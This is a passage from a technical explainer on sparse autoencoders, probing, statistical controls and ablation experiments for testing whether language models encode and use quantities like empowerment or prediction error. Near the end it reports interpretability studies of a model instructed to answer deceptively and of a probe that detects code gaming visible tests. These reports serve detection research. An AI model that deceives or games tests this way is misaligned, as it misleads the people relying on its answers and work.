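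Standard SAEs can still find information about the context, because attention has already brought it from earlier tokens into each activation. But their training doesn't reward a latent for staying active over a whole passage.

Temporal SAEs, which the group first described in 2025, add such a reward. They reserve 20% of their latents for high-level features and train these to rebuild as much of the activation as possible on their own. The other 80% account for what remains. An extra term in the loss then compares the high-level latents at neighbouring tokens. For text i, one half of this term is

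−log [ exp(s(zᵢ, zᵢ′)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ, zⱼ′)) ]

zᵢ is the list of high-level latents at one token, and zᵢ′ is the list at the token before it. The function s measures how similar two lists are, and the sum runs over all the texts in the batch. The other half is the same comparison starting from the earlier token. With two texts, if the similarity is 0.9 within a text and 0.1 between texts, the term is 0.37. If the latents were the same everywhere, both similarities would be 1 and the term would rise to 0.69, so the SAE can't reduce this term just by keeping its latents constant.

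On Gemma 2 2B, the temporal SAE rebuilt activations about as well as standard SAEs. Probes trained on its latents were better at identifying the topic of an exam question and which question a token came from. In a smaller model, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random one from the preceding 25 or so, instead of its immediate neighbour. The change raised accuracy by 11 points at identifying the question but lowered it by 10 on parts of speech.

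These tests involved topics and grammar, so they don't show whether a temporal SAE would recover a running count. A temporal SAE might suit a quantity that describes the whole game, such as how many trials have passed. It seems less suited to the uncertainty of individual elements, which changes abruptly as the prompt moves from "human" to "alien". The loss would discourage a high-level latent from following those changes, although a low-level latent still could.

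### Checking the reconstruction

Before interpreting any latent, researchers check how well the SAE rebuilds the activations and how many latents it needs. The standard measure of accuracy is the share of variance explained:

1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation and the sums run over all test activations. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the average. Researchers report this score alongside the average number of latents active per token, known as L0, because more latents make accurate reconstruction easier. With L0 at about 20, Bhalla and colleagues' temporal SAEs explained 94% of the variance in Pythia-160m's activations, but only 75% in those of the larger Gemma 2 2B.

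Another check is to replace the activation with its reconstruction while the model runs and measure how much worse the model predicts text. The usual measure is the increase in cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An increase of 0.1 means the geometric mean of p falls by about 10%.

This check can reveal damage that variance explained does not. McDougall and colleagues found that their SAEs explained roughly the same share of variance at all three places they were trained, but replacing the residual stream raised the loss more than replacing the output of attention or the MLP. This is probably because errors in the residual stream affect everything the later layers read, while errors in one component's output affect only that component's contribution.

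Both measures are averages, so an SAE can score well on both and still lose a particular quantity. For example, if empowerment accounts for 0.1% of the variance in a model's activations, an SAE could explain 99% of the variance and still omit empowerment completely. So a model may encode a quantity even if no latent tracks it. Researchers can check by training a linear probe on the remainder, x − x̂. If the probe can predict the quantity, the SAE failed to capture at least part of it.

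McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs introduce errors and completely miss some features that wider SAEs find. They say that measuring how much this matters in practice is an open problem, and that there is no consensus on how to judge an SAE's quality. Good scores don't show that an SAE is more useful than a random SAE or a simple linear probe.

Most published scores come from text like the SAE's training data. A study that uses an SAE on a game should therefore repeat the checks at the tokens where it records activations. It should also repeat the regression on the model's choices after replacing the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction, without changing any latents. If the weight on empowerment changes, the reconstruction itself is altering the behaviour the researchers want to explain.

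### Open collections

Researchers can sometimes use existing SAEs instead of training their own. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and Google DeepMind (2025) announced its successor in December. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models. Neuronpedia, an open platform for exploring the inside of language models, hosts these and many others.

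| Collection | Models covered |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2, all layers of the 2B and 9B models and some layers of the 27B model |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, all layers of the five models from 270M to 27B |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Llama Scope R1 | A Llama 8B model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 |
| Goodfire's SAE | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct |
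| Smaller releases by individual researchers | gpt-oss, Olmo 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models |

Pan and colleagues studied activations from Llama 3.1 70B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Neuronpedia doesn't list an SAE for the 70B model. Llama Scope has SAEs for the base version of the 8B model, and McDougall and colleagues report that SAEs usually transfer well from a base model to its instruction-tuned version with some further training. Llama Scope could therefore be a starting point for repeating the alchemy study with latents learned from general text.

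## Finding features that track the quantity

The basic search uses a separate SAE for each layer. Researchers collect samples that each pair an activation with the value of the target quantity at that moment. They run the activations through the SAE and calculate the correlation r between each latent's values and the quantity. An r of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation. The researchers then plot the strongest correlation in each layer by depth.

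Pan and colleagues ran this search for empowerment and uncertainty in every layer of Llama 3.1 70B. To find latents that track the model's binary choices, they fitted a logistic regression for each latent and kept the largest weight. Demircan and colleagues searched for prediction errors in Llama 3 70B. In the left-or-right game, their best latent, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58. In another task, where the model had to predict a simulated agent's moves around a five-by-five grid, several latents had correlations of at least 0.75.

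Demircan and colleagues argue against searching the 8,192 raw numbers of an activation, partly because so many comparisons make a real relation hard to distinguish from chance. But their SAEs have at least 8,192 latents, so searching the latents takes at least as many comparisons. Any advantage has to come from the latents being cleaner than the raw numbers.

### The largest of 8,192 chance correlations

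Even if none of a layer's 8,192 latents is related to the quantity, their correlations with it will scatter around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n for n independent samples. For 500 samples, that is 0.045. In a normal distribution, about one value in 8,192 lies more than 3.84 standard deviations from the mean, so the largest correlation, positive or negative, will be around 3.84 × 0.045, or 0.17.

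| Independent samples | Correlation that one latent, chosen in advance, exceeds 5% of the time | Largest correlation to expect among 8,192 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 35 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

(For 35 samples the bell curve is too rough. It would give 0.65, and the exact distribution gives 0.60.)

The largest correlation that arises by chance depends much more on the number of samples than on the number of latents. With 500 samples, searching all 80 layers of the model (655,360 latents) instead of one only raises it from 0.17 to about 0.21. The plot by depth shows the maximum for each layer, so it will hover around 0.17 even in layers that contain nothing relevant, which a reader could mistake for weak encoding throughout the model.

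This problem also arises in genetics. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, worked out how large the best chance correlation gets when someone searches many predictors. In their example, a standard method picked 25 of 47,292 gene measurements from 90 people to predict the activity of another gene, and the fitted values correlated with the real ones at 0.92. By the calculation above, the best single measurement would reach about 0.43 even if all of them were unrelated noise, and the best 25 together would do far better. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* therefore compares the 0.92 with what the best 25 unrelated predictors would achieve.

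The table is only a guide because real latents are not independent of each other and some are almost never active. A shuffle test gives a better threshold. Researchers keep the activations fixed, randomly reassign the quantity's values among the samples, and repeat the whole search, including the step that keeps the largest correlation. If they do this 1,000 times and the real maximum exceeds 950 of the shuffled maxima, it is significant at the usual 5% level. This threshold accounts for the overlap between latents because shuffling the quantity's values leaves that overlap unchanged.

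*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) applied the same idea to probes for continuous quantities. It shuffled the target ten times, averaged the probe's error on the shuffled data, and reported

1 − (error on the real task / error on the shuffled task)

An error of 12 on the real task and 20 on the shuffled one gives a score of 0.4. Ten shuffles are enough to estimate an average, but they can't establish a 5% threshold, because a meaningless result has a one-in-eleven chance of beating all ten.

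The other remedy is to choose the latent and the layer using half of the games, then measure that latent's correlation in the held-out half. Because researchers test only one latent in the second half, the threshold drops to 0.09 with 500 new samples. This also gives a fairer estimate of how strong the relation is, since the highest correlation among thousands of latents is usually due in part to luck, even if the latent does track the quantity.

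### Repeated elements and slow drift

These calculations assume independent samples, and a game rarely provides them. In the alchemy game, the same elements come back trial after trial. If 35 elements each appear on 100 trials, a researcher has 3,500 rows of data, but "human" has nearly the same empowerment every time, and a latent that responds to the word will have nearly the same value every time. An approximate formula for the effective number of samples is

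n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) ρ_f ρ_q)

Here n is the number of rows and m is the number of times each element appears. ρ_f measures how closely a latent's values agree across rows with the same element, and ρ_q does the same for the quantity. If both are 1, the 3,500 rows are equivalent to 35 independent samples. If both are 0.7, they are equivalent to about 71, and the largest correlation expected by chance is about 0.44. Treating every row as independent would put that figure at about 0.06.

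How to interpret a result for empowerment therefore depends largely on the number of distinct elements. The largest correlation that Pan and colleagues report for empowerment, 0.55, is far above chance with 500 independent samples but unremarkable with 35.

Uncertainty changes during play, which makes its repeated values less alike, but it often changes slowly. A feature that also drifts slowly can then appear to track uncertainty by chance. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed this problem in neuroscience. Many studies had reported neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, whose firing tracked the expected reward of one action. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, and paired them with the action values of an unrelated simulated learner. A standard test classified 42% of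 these neurons as tracking an action's value. When the firing rates didn't drift, the figure was just under 10%, about what two tests at the 5% level should produce.

The test also detected 42% of simulated neurons that did track an action's value, so a positive result was not evidence for or against a neuron tracking value. The test assumes that each trial provides new information, but two slowly drifting signals will often rise or fall together by chance over a few hundred trials.

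As a game goes on, the prompt gets longer, the list of elements grows and the record of failures piles up. Because of this drift, a latent that responds to the length of the text could appear to track uncertainty. Pairing the activations from one game with the quantity's values from another keeps the drift in both signals but removes any real connection between them. If the correlation in the correctly paired games is no higher than in the mismatched ones, drift is enough to explain it. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein used a method that avoids the drift problem to reanalyse recordings in which earlier work had identified action-value neurons, and they detected none. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, a later paper in the same debate, agrees that slow fluctuation in both signals makes such claims hard to establish.

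If the word "human" appears in both the training and held-out data, a latent that only recognises the word will do equally well on both. Researchers should therefore hold out whole elements when they study empowerment, and whole games when they study a quantity that drifts during a game.

### Quantities spread over many latents

The search can also miss a quantity that the model encodes well, because it looks for one latent that follows the quantity over its whole range. An SAE may divide that range among several latents.

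Suppose a quantity is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each of ten latents switches on for a different tenth of the range. The latent for the top tenth correlates with the quantity at 0.52. A latent next to the middle correlates at only 0.06 in absolute value, although it covers an equally narrow range. If a hundred latents divided the range instead, the best one would correlate at only 0.17, which is the chance level for 500 samples. A weighted sum of the original ten latents would correlate with the quantity at 0.995.

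The sparsity penalty can push SAEs towards this arrangement. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle, which is a simple manifold (a smooth curve or surface on which activations lie as some property varies). Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point, but a point halfway between two of them needs both at 0.71, a total of 1.41. A latent pointing straight at that point needs a value of only 1, so the penalty is smaller. The SAEs kept reducing their loss by giving each latent a shorter arc, which is known as tiling, and they used dozens of latents on the circle before the loss levelled off.

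Tiling a common manifold may leave too few latents for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of dividing up latents, in which the SAE minimises

Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents it gets, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains on that feature. If extra latents keep reducing the loss on a common manifold, they may be worth more there than on something rare. In one of their simulations, a single manifold absorbed so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them found only 3 million features. But when the points also varied in their distance from the circle's centre, the SAEs did not tile, and the loss levelled off early. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case is closer to real language models.

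In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (April 2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They then gave the model texts in which one property varied, such as temperature, colour, day of the week or year. For each property, the activations formed a smooth shape that took up only a few dimensions.

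One test of how the SAEs handled these shapes added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The fit kept improving well after the number of latents reached the number of dimensions. It would have stopped improving there if a small fixed group of latents had captured the shape. The SAEs had spread each shape over many overlapping latents, some responding to a narrow range and others to a broad one, which the paper calls dilution. In tests on artificial data, SAEs that could use an intermediate number of latents at once produced compact groups, while larger numbers led to dilution. A search for single latents may therefore succeed or fail because of this training setting.

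Years are a clear example. Most of the SAEs learned some latents for the final digit of the year and others for the decade. Over the years 1900 to 1999, a latent that is on only for years ending in 7 has a correlation of 0.03 with the year, and one that is on only for the 1950s has a correlation of 0.06. A search for a single latent that tracks the year would discard both, although ten latents for the final digit and ten for the decade would together identify each of these years exactly.

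Researchers can plot each latent's average value against the quantity. A latent that responds to only part of the range will show up as a hump, even if its correlation with the quantity is close to zero. Researchers can then choose a small group of latents to predict the quantity, using one part of the data to choose them and another to test the predictions.

Testing matters even more for groups of latents, because a search for the best combination has more chances to fit noise. Fan and colleagues show that when p predictors are independent and unrelated to the target, and the sample size n is large, n times the squared correlation of the best group of s predictors behaves like the sum of the s largest squares among p draws from a standard normal distribution. With 500 samples and 8,192 latents unrelated to the quantity, the best three would together reach a correlation of about 0.29 with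 it, and the best ten nearly 0.5.

Researchers can also form the groups without using the quantity. Latents that tile one manifold need not point in similar directions, and Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found that comparing directions did not recover the right groups. It worked better to examine which latents were active together. They used the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i)

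Here s_i is 1 when latent i is active and −1 when it isn't. h_i accounts for how often latent i is active overall, and J_ij measures the direct link between latents i and j. Latents that cover different parts of a range have strongly negative links because they are rarely active together, and these links identify a group just as well as positive ones do.

This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found an unexpected group related to measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. That group has no obvious connection with how rarely a player has tried an element, so anyone who found it while searching for "uncertainty" would still need to test it against the values from the game. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues describe this kind of grouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to several properties blur the groups.

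### Controls for memorised words and positions

A latent or a probe can pass all the statistical tests and still track something other than the quantity, such as the word itself. For example, a probe for parts of speech might learn that "walk" is usually a verb without using any grammatical information in the activation.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control for this that is still in use. A control task gives every word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, assigned a random part of speech to each distinct word in its dataset and relabelled all the sentences accordingly. A probe can only learn these labels by memorising words. Its selectivity is

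selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of five points, so its 95% is weak evidence that the model represents grammar. In Hewitt and Liang's tests on parts of speech, simple linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a probe with low selectivity may not have used the property, but the property could still be present.

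A single latent can't memorise much, but choosing the best of 8,192 gives the researcher similar freedom to fit the words. The equivalent control for the alchemy game would be to assign each element a fixed random empowerment value and repeat the search. This also preserves the repetition in the data, so it gives the right threshold for 35 elements without having to estimate the effective sample size.

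*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to control for position. Its probes predicted which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would succeed when the experimenters copied them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position alone. As one control, the experimenters shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In the game, researchers could restrict shuffling to the values of elements available on the same trial, which would rule out latents that merely track how long the game has lasted.

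### Controls for related quantities

Random labels can't deal with a property that really does go together with the quantity. Elements with high empowerment may also have more common names, and shuffling destroys the link with word frequency along with the link with empowerment. Researchers therefore have to measure the rival property and correct for it. The partial correlation between a latent f and a quantity q, with the rival z held fixed, is

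r_fq·z = (r_fq − r_fz r_qz) / √((1 − r_fz²)(1 − r_qz²))

Suppose a latent correlates with empowerment at 0.5 and with word frequency at 0.7, and the two properties correlate with each other at 0.6. After controlling for word frequency, the latent's correlation with empowerment is only 0.14, so word frequency would account for most of the original correlation.

Demircan and colleagues compared how well the latents tracked competing quantities. In one task, Llama read a long random walk between 15 places arranged in three clusters. It could have learned only which place tends to follow which, or a longer-range map of how often each place comes up in the future. The best latent for the longer-range map had a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.49 for the simpler table of transitions. The gap was much wider for the error signals that would update each of these, at 0.60 against 0.18. In the grid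 task, they added a learner trained on random rewards, and the latents matched it less well than they matched the learner trained on the true rewards.

These comparisons make it more likely that the latents track the intended quantity, but they don't show that the model needs it. In the random-walk task, Demircan and colleagues could also decode whether a place connected two clusters, from about layer 20 onwards, although predicting the next place doesn't require this. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a property, such as the tense of a verb or whether its subject was singular, with models trained on tasks that didn't. When the models learned their word representations from scratch, probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases, so networks evidently keep a good deal of information that their task doesn't require.

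### Latents that respond to particular words

*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent attempt to find confounds in SAE latents. Several earlier studies had compared a model's activations on worked-out reasoning with those on ordinary text, and called the latents that differed most "reasoning features". Ma, Liang and colleagues repeated this selection in six open models, with 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They ranked latents by Cohen's d, the difference between a latent's average activations on the two kinds of text divided by the standard deviation, and kept the top 100 for each combination. These latents distinguished reasoning from other text fairly well, with an average d between about 0.7 and 1.0 in the main results.

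Ma and colleagues then took ordinary text and inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each supposed reasoning feature. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded, depending on the combination. This range includes effects as small as a d of 0.2, and they classified each feature by its strongest response across several ways of inserting the words, which makes finding a response more likely. Counting only large effects, with a d of at least 0.8, the range in the main results is still 23% to 66%.

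For the latents that passed, Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. It guessed what pattern a latent was detecting, wrote texts with that pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning to remove it. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the latent at more than half its previous maximum, and a paraphrase counted if the latent stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. None of the 248 latents they examined met their standard for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to the formal style of a textbook problem.

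A latent that usually tracks reasoning could still fail this test, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find a few cases where it didn't. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many latents, in which case no single latent would pass.

They give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose the activations on reasoning text contain a fixed cue of strength 1, such as the direction for the word "wait", plus a varied part of the same total strength spread over 100 other directions. Each of those directions has a typical strength of about 0.1. If the sparsity weight λ is 0.4, the penalty takes 0.2 off every latent, so the cue's latent falls to 0.8 and most of the others fall to zero. By their theorem, the SAE keeps at most about 5% of the varied part's squared strength, compared with 64% of the cue's. The simplified model assumes that the SAE already has the right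 directions, so the penalty causes all of the loss.

The insertion test needs careful interpretation for empowerment. A latent that activates on "human" in a recipe may still carry knowledge that makes the element useful in the game, since anyone who knows about humans can guess that they combine with many things. A more informative test changes the quantity's value but keeps the word. Uncertainty already changes this way, because it falls each time the player uses an element. For empowerment, researchers could tell the model that humans can't combine with anything in this version of the game. If the latent for "human" stays as active as before, it tracks something about the word rather than the element's value in this game.

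### Reading a positive or a negative result

A search may find nothing because the model doesn't represent the quantity, because there are too few samples, because the quantity is spread over many latents, or because the SAE is unreliable. Huang and colleagues found that in one TopK SAE, rewording the text switched off 94% of the active latents closest to the cutoff, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. A latent that is active exactly when a feature is present, in 5% of samples, has a correlation of 1 with that feature. If the latent switches off in a third of those samples, the correlation drops to about 0.8. A latent with a weaker correlation to begin with could drop below the chance level, and the search would miss it.

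If the search finds no latent that tracks empowerment, researchers can run a linear probe on the raw activations, which doesn't depend on the SAE. They can also test the search itself, for example by printing a random number just before each element's name, confirming that the model can repeat it when asked, and searching for that number at the same tokens. If the search misses the number too, its failure to find empowerment is very weak evidence that the model doesn't encode it. If the search finds the number easily, and neither a group of latents nor the probe recovers empowerment, the model probably doesn't encode empowerment in a simple form at those tokens. It could still encode empowerment elsewhere, or in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

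A positive result that survives the controls supports the claim that the quantity is encoded at a particular layer and type of token, but it doesn't establish where the model computes it. The residual stream carries information forward, so a quantity that the model computes in layer 20 may be easiest to isolate in layer 50, and some layers' SAEs may isolate it better than others. The peak correlation is also uncertain. With 100 independent samples, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.075, which makes it hard to rank a layer at 0.55 above one at 0.50. A strong correlation also doesn't show that the model's choices depend on the latent. To test that, researchers have to change the latent's value while the model is playing.

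## Changing features to test whether the model uses them

Researchers test whether a latent affects a model's choices by running the model on the same input with and without a change to the latent, then comparing the choices. The change can be ablation, which sets the latent to zero, or clamping, which sets it to some other value.

### How the edit works

An SAE treats an activation as a sum of contributions, each a latent's value f multiplied by its direction d. To ablate a set S of latents, researchers subtract their contributions from the activation h and let the later layers run on the result:

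h′ = h − Σ_{i∈S} fᵢ dᵢ

To clamp latent i at a value c, they add the difference between c and its current value:

h′ = h + (c − fᵢ) dᵢ

Clamping a feature to a higher value tests whether increasing it changes behaviour in the expected direction. Templeton et al. (2026; first released in 2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and could steer the model in ways that matched their interpretations of the features.

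Some studies instead change the latent and then replace the whole activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction. This also discards the reconstruction error e = h − ĥ, where ĥ is the unedited reconstruction. To avoid this, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds the error back to the edited reconstruction, and *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) subtracts contributions as in the formula above. The two methods give the same result.

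The toy SAE from earlier shows why the error matters. The activation (1.5, 0.87) contained two features, but only latent 1 was active, so the reconstruction was (1.5, 0). Subtracting latent 1's contribution from the activation leaves (0, 0.87), which still contains a trace of feature 2. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction and setting latent 1 to zero gives (0, 0), which removes that trace. If the model's choice then changes, losing feature 2 could be the reason, even though the researchers meant to change only latent 1.

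In a real model, the reconstruction error can be much larger than the edit. In Tiwari and colleagues' study of truth in Gemma 2 9B, the reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the activations, where 1 means the same direction. A reconstruction with that similarity differs from the activation by at least 46% of the activation's length. Subtracting the 16 latents that mattered to both the probe and the model removed only 5.7% of that length. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction would therefore have changed it about eight times as much as the subtraction did.

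These errors also follow a pattern and affect the model's predictions. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that the size of a small SAE's error on a token strongly predicts the size of a larger SAE's error on the same token. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirmed an earlier finding that replacing an activation with its reconstruction changes the model's predictions more than moving it the same distance in a uniformly random direction. The gap generally shrank when the random directions were chosen to resemble the spread of real activations, though this varied by layer. Researchers who do swap in a reconstruction should therefore compare the edited reconstruction with an unedited one, not with the original model.

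### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of test without SAEs, using BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They trained a linear classifier to read a grammatical property from BERT's final activations, removed the directions the classifier relied on, and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until a new classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how accurately BERT could still predict words. Its accuracy before the removal was about 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

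| Property | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of phrases | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech, broad categories | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could read the ends of phrases well (guessing the most common label scores 58.5%), but removing this information didn't harm word prediction, so BERT encoded the property without using it at that point. Removing part of speech did far more harm than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses it. The result for grammatical relation is harder to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of the activation's 768 directions, and removing random ones did almost as much harm. Only about five points of the 87-point fall go beyond the random control, though Elazar and colleagues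 count this property as important for word prediction.

In these tests, the input included the word BERT was predicting. When the experimenters hid that word, accuracy was 57.7% before anything was removed. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for removing random directions. Removing a property can therefore have no effect on one kind of input and a small effect on another.

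The results also depend on the removal method. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original method with two more precise ones, mean projection and LEACE. With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of three cases. This did not happen with either of the newer methods.

### Prediction errors that Llama uses

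Demircan and colleagues provide the clearest example of a quantity in a decision task that a model both encodes and uses. In their left-or-right game, Llama 3 70B's first pick led to an "apple" or an "orange" and earned nothing, and its second pick earned points and ended the episode. Playing well requires learning that the first pick matters because of where it leads. The 70B model played 100 runs of 30 episodes, with random picks in the first seven episodes of each run. It scored well above chance and often found the best strategy, while the 8B model did not improve beyond chance.

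The researchers compared Llama with a Q-learning agent, which keeps a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After an action that earns r and leads to state s′, the agent computes a prediction error δ and updates the value:

δ = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

Here γ is the weight on future rewards and α is the learning rate. Suppose the agent values going left at 2 and has learned that the best action at the apple is worth 6. Going left earns no immediate reward, so with γ at 0.99 the error is 5.94 − 2 = 3.94. With α at 0.1, the value of going left rises to about 2.39. A "myopic" agent with γ at zero would never learn to value going left.

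Demircan and colleagues fitted three models to Llama's picks and scored them by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Q-learning scored 2,729 and the myopic model 2,864. The third model, which repeats past picks, scored 5,745, worse than chance. Q-learning's advantage over the myopic model was consistent across runs (p = 0.001) but small. If the fits cover the 4,600 picks that Llama made itself, Q-learning typically gave the actual pick a probability of about 55%, compared with 54% for the myopic model and 50% for guessing.

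The researchers set to zero the layer-34 latent that best tracked the prediction error. They did this just before each pick by replacing the layer's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, with that latent zeroed. Llama then earned significantly fewer points, and its picks resembled Q-learning less. As a control, they zeroed the latent in the same layer that had the lowest correlation with the prediction error, and this did not make the picks less like Q-learning.

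The control also used a reconstruction, so the reconstruction alone can't explain the difference. But a latent with a very low correlation might be off almost all the time, so zeroing it would change almost nothing. A stronger control would use unrelated latents whose removal changes the activation by the same amount.

Demircan and colleagues also multiplied the latent by −10. In later layers, the strongest correlations with both action values and prediction errors fell substantially. (An early version of the paper calls this edit clamping, but clamping would set a latent at 0.5 to −10, while multiplying changes it to −5.) A ReLU latent is never negative in a normal run, so this edit produces unusual activations, and part of the fall could be due to general damage.

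In the grid task, Llama read the moves of 50 Q-learning agents and predicted what each would do next. It predicted the same moves better when the prompt gave the true rewards rather than random ones, so it was using the rewards. The researchers then zeroed four latents with correlations of at least 0.75, in four layers from layer 40 onwards. This made Llama's predictions significantly worse, while zeroing the least correlated latents in the same layers hardly changed them.

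Llama could have produced some of these results by copying the actions from the highest-scoring episode instead of learning values. In the small grid, this simpler strategy made predictions similar to Llama's. But in a seven-by-seven grid with random starting positions, copying performed around chance, while Llama could still predict the agents' moves.

The random-walk task has no rewards, but a learner can use the same kind of error to map which places tend to come up later. Zeroing the best latent, in layer 64, cut Llama's accuracy at predicting the next place from 24.3% to 18.9%. The highest possible accuracy was 25%, because each place has four equally likely successors.

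These experiments are strong evidence that Llama uses the latents, but weaker evidence that it uses the prediction error itself, especially in the left-or-right game. The latent in that game correlated with the error at 0.58, so the two share only about a third of their variance. Ablation removes the whole latent, including any information it carries about the size of the reward or about surprise in general. Swapping the latent's values between two moments with the same reward but different prediction errors could separate these.

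### Features that a probe reads and features that change answers

Tiwari and colleagues started from a probe and asked which of its features affected behaviour. They worked at the last prompt token in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used an SAE with 16,384 latents. They ranked the latents in two ways:

probe alignment = |w · dᵢ|

output sensitivity = average of |∂M / ∂fᵢ|

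Here w is the probe's direction and M is the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False". The derivative measures how much M would change if the latent changed slightly. The top 100 latents on each list had 12 in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. The overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 latents.

Removing 16 latents that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked highly only for the probe. But the researchers chose the shared set partly because the output was sensitive to those latents, and they excluded such latents from the probe-only set. This selection favours the shared set, so the gap is weaker evidence than it seems. When they ranked the latents on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, with 12.2% for the shared set and 8.5% for the probe-only set.

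Comparing other ways of choosing 16 latents is more informative. These are averages over five repetitions:

| How the researchers chose the 16 latents | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's reading, including how active each latent is | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest probe alignment | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest output sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
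| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Output sensitivity alone did no better than probe alignment alone, so it can't fully explain the shared set's effect. Both measures ignore how active a latent is. A latent can therefore rank highly on either one even if it is almost always off, and removing it while it is off does nothing.

The best set in the table came from the probe, without any measurement of the model's output. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so Gemma does use the truth signal that the probe detects. The study is therefore not an example of a model ignoring a quantity it encodes, but it does show that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which latents carry the part of the signal that the model uses.

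In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared latents flipped 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way. The edit made the model favour "False" but did not make it more honest, since the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%.

### When an ablation changes nothing

If a model's choices stay the same after an ablation, it may not use the quantity, but several other explanations are possible. Researchers can tell them apart by probing the edited activations and making further edits.

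| Explanation | What probes find after the edit | What a further edit does |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't use the quantity | The quantity is gone wherever the model could read it | Removing every known copy still has no effect |
| Wrong latent, or only part of the signal | The quantity is still readable in the edited activation | Removing a larger group or the whole direction changes choices |
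| Redundant copy | The quantity is gone here but readable at another token or in another direction | Removing all the copies together changes choices |
| Later layers compensate | The quantity may reappear in later layers | Holding later components at their normal values reveals an effect |

Tiwari and colleagues found a clear case of an incomplete edit with a second probe, which used activations from the open model Qwen3-8B to distinguish correct code from code that only passes the visible tests. Only 26% of the probe's signal survived in the SAE's reconstruction, and the other 74% was in the error. Removing 50 selected latents flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction, but only 2.1% on the real activation. If this ablation didn't change the model's code, researchers would learn almost nothing about whether the model uses the signal.

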